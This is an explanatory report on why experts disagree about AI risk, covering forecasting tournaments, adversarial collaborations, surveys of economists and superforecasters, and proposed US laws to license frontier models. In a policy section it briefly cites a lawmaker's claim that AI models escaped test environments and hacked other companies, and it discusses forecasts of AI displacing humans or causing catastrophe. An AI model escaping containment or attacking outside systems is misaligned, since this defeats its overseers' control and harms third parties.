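The event in the top row, which did most to bring the sides together, is METR or a similar group concluding by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all three things "in the wild". One pair was a sceptic with the alias Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. If testers find these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening their gap to about 30 percentage points. If they don't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two cases by the average of the pair's own forecasts, about 22% for a positive finding. On their logarithmic measure, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement,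 or roughly one point out of 22.7.

Yael has no reason to expect even that much convergence. She gives a positive finding a 31.5% chance, and by her forecast the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because someone who updates by the standard rules can't expect their own estimate to move in a known direction. Blake gives a positive finding only a 15% chance and so expects the gap to shrink by almost two points. The predicted convergence comes mostly from Blake's expectation that Yael will turn out to have worried too much.

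Arithmetic also keeps the figure low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves if they gave more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate above 1%. And if two people knew of a single event that would probably settle their dispute, they would already disagree less. Several surprises at once could matter more than any one of them, but the project did not ask how people would respond to a combination. Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of many of the cruxes is mostly noise.

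Two of the events are rules. The median person in each group would not change their risk estimate if the American government made testing compulsory, although the concerned group gave this an 80% chance of happening. An enforced international pause would lower the concerned group's estimate to 9%. These answers are not good estimates of e, the share of the risk that a rule removes, because most participants seem to have considered everything the event would tell them about the world. A government might impose testing because something alarming had happened, so learning of the rule could raise someone's risk estimate even if the rule itself reduced the risk.

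### The same danger in different centuries

The two sides were close on some long-range questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median probability of at least one of these was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

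| Period in which AI causes one of the bad outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The agreement over a thousand years is partly a coincidence, because the two groups reached similar totals from different forecasts. The concerned group put most of its probability of a bad outcome before 2100, while the sceptics put most of theirs after it. Sceptics who doubt that anyone can forecast the next eighty years presumably trust their thousand-year forecasts even less.

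The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Asked why powerful AI would take so long to displace people, sceptics pointed to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult tasks have delayed the whole technology. They also expected robots to lag behind software. Sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

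Timing affects the case for regulation even if the total danger is similar. Someone who expects the trouble after 2200 can reasonably think that later governments will know more and write better rules, but someone who expects it before 2045 can't wait for those governments to act.

Participants also disagreed about what an event would mean. The organisers asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would be a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others that dangerous AI was close, much as Eva and Finn drew opposite conclusions from one laboratory report. These differences of opinion did not follow the division between the two groups.

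### Whose change of mind would count?

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to beliefs that are not about AI. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived a long time. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

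Readers of the institute's summary drew different lessons from this. One argued that a complicated theory is probably weak if it fails to persuade people selected for their accuracy. Another replied, in effect, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history can't provide the evidence. A third asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The project did not test this, though it would be easy to.

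Each side's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Nate Soares, would halve their estimates of catastrophe. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate if the researchers did this. Resolving this second question is also likely to widen the gap between the groups, because both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and if they don't, the concerned participants will become more worried while the sceptics' views stay the same.

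This may happen because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only if important evidence has appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely than simple deference to their group, but they did not measure how much participants cared about their peers' approval, and they leave separating the two influences as a goal for future work. Gina and Hal also judged a scientist by his conclusion, without any wish to please their friends. But if each side learns mainly from its own members, mistakes that the members share will last longer.

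### Does a good record show whom to trust?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
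|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, that language models were improving faster than nearly everyone expected, could account for all four outcomes, so the right figure is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

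Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on the first and more accurate on the second. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more capture of carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than actually occurred, but the experts were further off. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or one that assumes nothing will change, though many questions concerned rare events or slow processes, which favour such rules.

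The experts' better record on AI progress is weaker evidence about catastrophe than it seems. In the 2023 project, the two sides already agreed that very powerful AI was likely by 2100, and progress in most particular abilities hardly affected their estimates of catastrophe. Rapid progress weakens the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI that could threaten humanity, but not their argument that killing everyone is hard or their doubt that AI would want to.

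The institute also tested the connection and found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If the scores captured only a quarter of the real variation in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of 169. More questions will resolve in 2030, but accuracy over eight years may not carry over to eighty, and most research on superforecasters covers questions that close within two years.

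Someone deciding on a rule therefore can't use track records to choose between 0.12% and 20%. Averaging helps with short-run questions, where the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But when two estimates are this far apart, the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues use to combine probabilities, gives 1.7%. Ben would support a rule if he thought the harm more than 3.3% likely, so he would be for it using the ordinary mean and against it using the geometric mean of the odds.

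Sceptics are not always relaxed about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy response was the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". Such people might support costly precautions, though the project did not ask which ones.

### Do people change their minds in other debates?

Some researchers still hope that better-organised argument will help experts agree. MIT's survey on which AI risks to prioritise used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see how the group answered. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found more disagreement about harms with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about harms like cybercrime. It suggests that adversarial collaboration may resolve disagreements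 that the Delphi rounds could not.

The evidence so far suggests that adversarial collaboration produces only modest convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that people had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several had learned when their own theory holds and when their rival's does. Nearly all would take part in another collaboration, and most thought the work was better than their usual research.

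None of the 29 said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. If some projects had a clear winner, we would expect some losers to admit it. Perhaps most results were mixed, as one of the neutral referees thought, or the losers did not answer the survey or did not recognise that they had lost. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the AI project.

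The scholars in these collaborations could run a new experiment and look at the result, whereas the AI sceptics and the concerned group could only exchange arguments about an event that had not happened. Under Aumann's theorem, people who share a prior and trust each other's reasoning can persuade each other just by exchanging estimates, but these participants did neither. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the version of the study published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

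A discussion can change the views of people who have not heard the arguments before. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

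Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 75% stayed in the same band. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but it is fairly clear that the people newest to the subject moved most.

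People who already know an argument have good reason not to change their minds when they hear it again. They may also be set in their views, and the survey can't distinguish the two explanations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% began at 40% or higher, so they resembled neither the public nor the sceptics in the 2023 project. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Running the same event with a persuasive sceptic as the main speaker would show whether newcomers respond to the strength of the case or simply move towards the speaker's view.

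## Do experts disagree more about how fast AI will advance, what it will do, or what should be done?

In the 2023 project, the two sides agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most work by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. That suggests experts differ less over the speed of AI progress than over its effects, but 22 people are too few to be sure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey on speed, effects and policy, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, and they took about eight hours on average to complete it.

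Participants read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The average economist gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Participants then forecast the American economy under each scenario and overall, and said which of six policies they supported.

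### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Forecasts of growth can vary because each forecaster is unsure or because forecasters disagree with one another. Karger and colleagues separate these two causes with a method they illustrate using two imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
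| Max | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

Suppose we toss a coin to choose Lena or Max, use that person's probabilities to draw whether progress is rapid, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast. If we repeat this many times, the growth rates will have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about 6.05. The method divides this variance into four parts, two for uncertainty and two for disagreement.

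The pooled forecast is 7.6% growth if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't. Lena's forecast has more weight in the rapid figure because she thinks rapid progress is more likely. If Lena and Max both accepted these two figures and disagreed only about the odds of rapid progress, Lena would expect growth of about 4.4% and Max about 2.8%. Each is about 0.8 points from the midpoint, and squaring that gives about 0.65, so disagreement about speed accounts for 11% of the 6.05.

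| Source of variation | Lena and Max | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Own uncertainty about how fast AI will advance | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about how fast AI will advance | 11% | 0.3% |

Lena and Max disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance, while the economists disagreed almost entirely about how much growth to expect at a given level of AI. More than four-fifths of the variation came from the economists' own uncertainty. The pattern was similar for 2050 and for other outcomes. In forecasts of the 2050 labour force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work), disagreement about outcomes made up 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about speed made up 0.2%.

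The economists disagreed about speed, even though that disagreement made up only 0.3% of the variance. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the variances imply that, taken together, they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to annual growth, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% would raise a growth forecast by roughly 0.13 points. Even if 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen, disagreement about speed would have made up only about 5% of the variance.

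The 16.1% also includes some disagreement that has little to do with what AI does. About two-thirds of the 16.1%, or 10.5 points, came from scenarios in which AI progress is slow or moderate. Economists explained their forecasts partly by trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration, and people who disagree about those would disagree about growth even without AI.

Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists differed most over how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it anything from 17% to 60%, and the merged calculation counts the resulting differences as disagreement about outcomes. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so the correction seems small, moving roughly one point of the 16.1 back to disagreement about speed.

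### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the scenarios differently. Each scenario combined research, programming, creative work and robotics, so two economists could both assume rapid progress but imagine quite different machines. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. The researchers think the effect was limited, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than described.

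The economist Tom Cunningham, who compared forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters largely accept the same economic logic but differ over whether very powerful AI will arrive. Daron Acemoglu assumes modest systems when he estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while models that predict explosive growth assume systems that can replace human labour in both production and research.

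The surveyed economists did not forecast extraordinary growth when told to assume superhuman AI, though they should have if Cunningham is right. For the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.3% a year to 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, which is below the average for 1951 to 1973. They gave economic reasons, arguing that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that energy, chips and data centres would be in short supply.

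But economists may not have fully taken the assumption into account. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have relied on it too much. Their sample may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, who are at the centre of the dispute Cunningham describes. Cunningham could be right about the distance between Acemoglu and the heads of AI companies, and Karger and colleagues could still be right about the differences among economists.

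A pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found something similar with a different kind of expert. Eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the methods.

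| Median forecast of a threefold acceleration | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

One possible test result therefore removed most of the gap. Results on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would not have helped narrow it, since many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

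The study also asked about four extreme events, including worldwide energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. Specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level generality, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst. These medians come from groups of eight and ten people, so a few different recruits could have changed them a good deal. Still, the participants could name evidence that would lead them to agree on speed, but they disagreed about its effects even when they assumed the same speed.

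### Similar forecasts, different policies

Karger and colleagues also asked participants how six policies would affect growth and labour force participation, and whether the government should adopt them.

| Policy | Economists' forecast of its effect on participation in 2030 | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.5 points | 71.8% | 78.5% |
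| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Large federal programme of AI research | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use, paid out to consumers | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | +1 point | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists thought the job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, but they supported it least. They were almost three times as likely to support a basic income, which they expected to reduce participation. So raising participation was evidently not their main aim.

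The public was about four times as likely as economists to want the job guarantee, although the two groups expected similar economies. Their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.4% and 2.5%, and for labor force participation 62% and 61%. Differences this small can't account for the 43-point gap in support. Different values are an obvious possible explanation. Someone who thinks everyone willing to work deserves a job may accept more waste to provide one than someone who cares more about total output.

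The tax on electricity is a clearer case, because the median forecast in both groups was no change in growth or participation. Yet 55.2% of the public supported the tax, compared with 30.5% of economists. It takes money from heavy users of AI and gives it to consumers, so the two groups may disagree about who should gain from the technology.

Other explanations are possible, because a policy affects more than growth and participation. Some economists objected that guaranteed jobs would be make-work, or would draw people away from more productive employers. Those are predictions about the policy's cost (C in the opening condition), which the survey didn't fully measure. The public also expected the guarantee to raise participation by two points, twice what the economists expected. And someone who might need such a job has a stronger personal reason to want it than an economist with a secure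 post.

Something particular to economists seems to contribute to the disagreement. Only 14% of them supported the guarantee, compared with about 35% of the AI experts and 29% of the superforecasters. Economists may know more about how such schemes fail, or they may share a professional preference for markets, and we can't tell which from the survey. The economists who took part may also be unrepresentative, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds and only 147 finished. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but could not adjust for opinions that made people more willing to answer.

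In every group, between 69% and 79% supported retraining, even though economists expected it to add only 0.1 points to growth. Most economists agreed on this modest policy despite disagreeing about growth.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel had 339 experts at launch, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the public.

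Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the variation, and their own uncertainty accounted for 49%. Among the economists forecasting growth, disagreement accounted for only about 16%. One likely reason is that growth has a long and fairly stable record, which gives everyone the same starting point. The panel had hardly any record to use for other questions, such as how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. A quarter of the experts thought it would be most of the revenue, and another quarter thought it would be less than 10%.

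The experts' professions explained little of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. By contrast, the toxicologists' and nanoscientists' jobs did help predict how much danger they saw. But the panel's early questions were mostly about what AI will do and how widely people will use it, and these may divide professions less than questions about danger do.

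The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario of AI progress as the best match. The first version of the panel's report mistakenly presented their average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, as the probabilities of those scenarios. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose rapid, 28% slow and the rest moderate would see almost no chance of rapid being the most popular choice. Another expert might also answer 23% for rapid because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it. A blogger called titotal published a full explanation of the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

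The panel's results drew another complaint in February 2026, when the institute published Wave 5, which asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary left out important qualifications that appear in the full report. Good Judgment runs forecasting competitions and has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection could still be right.

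Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the panel also answered a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, but expected slightly less growth if it happened, 3.0% instead of 3.3%. Again, economists who disagreed about how fast AI would advance expected similar growth from it.

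### When the forecasts met events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in Wave 1 of its panel and again in Wave 8, in the spring of 2026. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 (technology of the decade), electricity an 8 (of the century), agriculture a 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans a 10.

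The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Nobody had organised a debate between the two groups during those nine months, so events may have narrowed the gap, something argument largely failed to do in the 2023 project. But the question was about importance, not danger, and most people's ratings changed very little. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of those who lowered their rating may have read the same news differently, and others may have used a vague scale inconsistently.

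Wave 8 also asked about a benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For eight-hour tasks, experts gave a median date of 2030 and superforecasters 2028. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so even 2028 looks late, although 80% reliability is a demanding standard.

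Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on AI in science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

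The experts had not given a separate forecast for 2026, but we can estimate what their answers implied. Suppose an expert thought a solution was equally likely in each year until one arrived. A 60% chance over 15 years then gives

1 − 0.4^(1.2/15) ≈ 7%

for the roughly 1.2 years between the survey and the proof. The same calculation gives about 12% for someone who answered 81% and 3% for someone who answered 30%. If they expected AI to improve over time, as most presumably did, their implied figures for 2026 would be lower still. So the proof favours the optimists' view of progress over the sceptics' by about four to one, and it surprised nearly everybody.

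One event can't show that experts' forecasts are generally too slow, although the tournament's results suggest the same thing. The proof is also weak evidence of how AI will affect the economy. Mathematicians can check a proof without rebuilding a factory or persuading a hospital to change its procedures, and economists who forecast modest growth cited the delays such changes cause.

### Where speed matters more

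The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
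| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of AI progress affects these forecasts far more than those for growth, and it can determine whether someone supports a rule. Ben, in the opening example, would support the rule if he thought the harm more than 3.3% likely. Suppose he accepts the panel's estimates for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and treats anything short of rapid progress as slow. If he gives rapid progress a 14% chance, his estimate of the danger is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2%, or 3.1%, and he opposes the rule. If he gives it a 20% chance, his estimate is 3.6% and he supports the rule.

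But disagreement about speed can't fully explain the widest gaps. If everyone accepted these estimates, someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk five times higher than someone certain of slow progress. The two sides' median estimates in 2023 were more than a hundredfold apart, though the project used a stricter definition of catastrophe. The rest of that gap must come from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do.

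Faster progress also brings larger benefits, and delaying them counts against any rule that slows AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecasts put American life expectancy in 2100 at 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, and economic growth in advanced economies at 5% a year by 2050 if progress is rapid. Yet forecasters expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI advances.

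By a rough calculation, the lives rapid progress would save and the expected deaths it would cause are nearly equal. If the number of lives saved rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050 and then stays there, the total by 2100 is about 69 million. Rapid progress also adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and a tenth of today's population is about 800 million people, so the expected loss is at least 64 million lives. Both totals have large omissions, since the first leaves out the extra decade of life and the second assumes the smallest catastrophe that meets the definition. Two experts who accept all these forecasts could reasonably disagree about whether to slow down, depending on how much they care about longer lives and about the worst outcomes. Actual rules also wouldn't offer a direct choice between the two scenarios.

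In Wave 9, the panel's median expert and median superforecaster also both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts don't show whether panelists support such a restriction, since a person can expect one and oppose it.

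Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would reduce the need for government action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

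## Which disagreements about AI regulation turn on facts and which on values?

By December 2026 the US Congress had three bills that would let officials block a dangerous frontier model altogether. People who argue about such measures rarely separate their forecasts from their value judgements. The opening condition, w × p × e × H > C, helps separate them. The probability p and the rule's effect e are matters of fact, the weight w is a value judgement, and the harm H and the cost C involve both.

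### Should governments license or slow frontier AI?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he wants the government to have the power to block training or release, and wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He argues for a law because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it", which is a claim about how much risk a law would remove. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but it removes less risk than a law because any rival can drop its promise.

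The three bills differ in how far they rely on the companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

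Supporters of the same bill can have different reasons. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes two sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", and likes that Utah could still set its own safeguards. Jacobs's argument depends on p and on how little voluntary restraint achieves. Maloy's is about who should carry the burden of proof, so it could hold even if the forecast danger were much lower. Her point about Utah is about who has authority, which the five terms leave out.

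David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that industry leaders are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection is about C and who bears it. Suppose testing and paperwork cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million, while a startup earning $5 million could not pay it.

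Whether Sacks is right depends on whom a rule covers. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set duties according to a developer's size, and one of its Republican sponsors said it covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Other measures apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. They may be right if, for example, large customers start to demand the same tests from every supplier. Researchers could test this by asking startups what they spent before and after such a law took effect.

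Sacks also distrusts the companies' motives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His suspicion gets only partial support from a draft bill that Anthropic was quietly showing to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it looked like business interests winning out over safety. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Lawmakers have good reason to be wary of advice from a company that writes lenient rules for itself. But a company trying to crush small rivals with fixed costs would presumably want heavy rules,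 and critics called this draft too weak.

Sacks's objection also depends on p, the chance of catastrophe, which he doesn't give. Someone who put p at 10% and expected the rule to cut it by a third would hardly reject the rule for the sake of startups. So the dispute between Sacks and Amodei seems to be about facts, though Sacks presents it as being about motives.

Bengio would go further than Amodei. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* article, he and his co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They also wanted developers to have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. Amodei rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

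Amodei and Bengio disagree about what a careful company can achieve by staying in the AI race. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and claims that competitors then become much more interested in that practice. Bengio, who urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, evidently thinks commercial pressure is stronger than the influence of a good example. A historian could test this by listing the safety practices Anthropic introduced, then counting how many its rivals adopted and how many Anthropic later weakened.

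California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Bengio supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared that it would hurt academic and open research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size instead of how risky their uses were, and that small models might prove just as dangerous. His main reason was a doubt about e. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

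### Two accounts of where AI is going

Many people on both sides of the licensing dispute draw on one of two detailed accounts of the future, both published in April 2025. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The other is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

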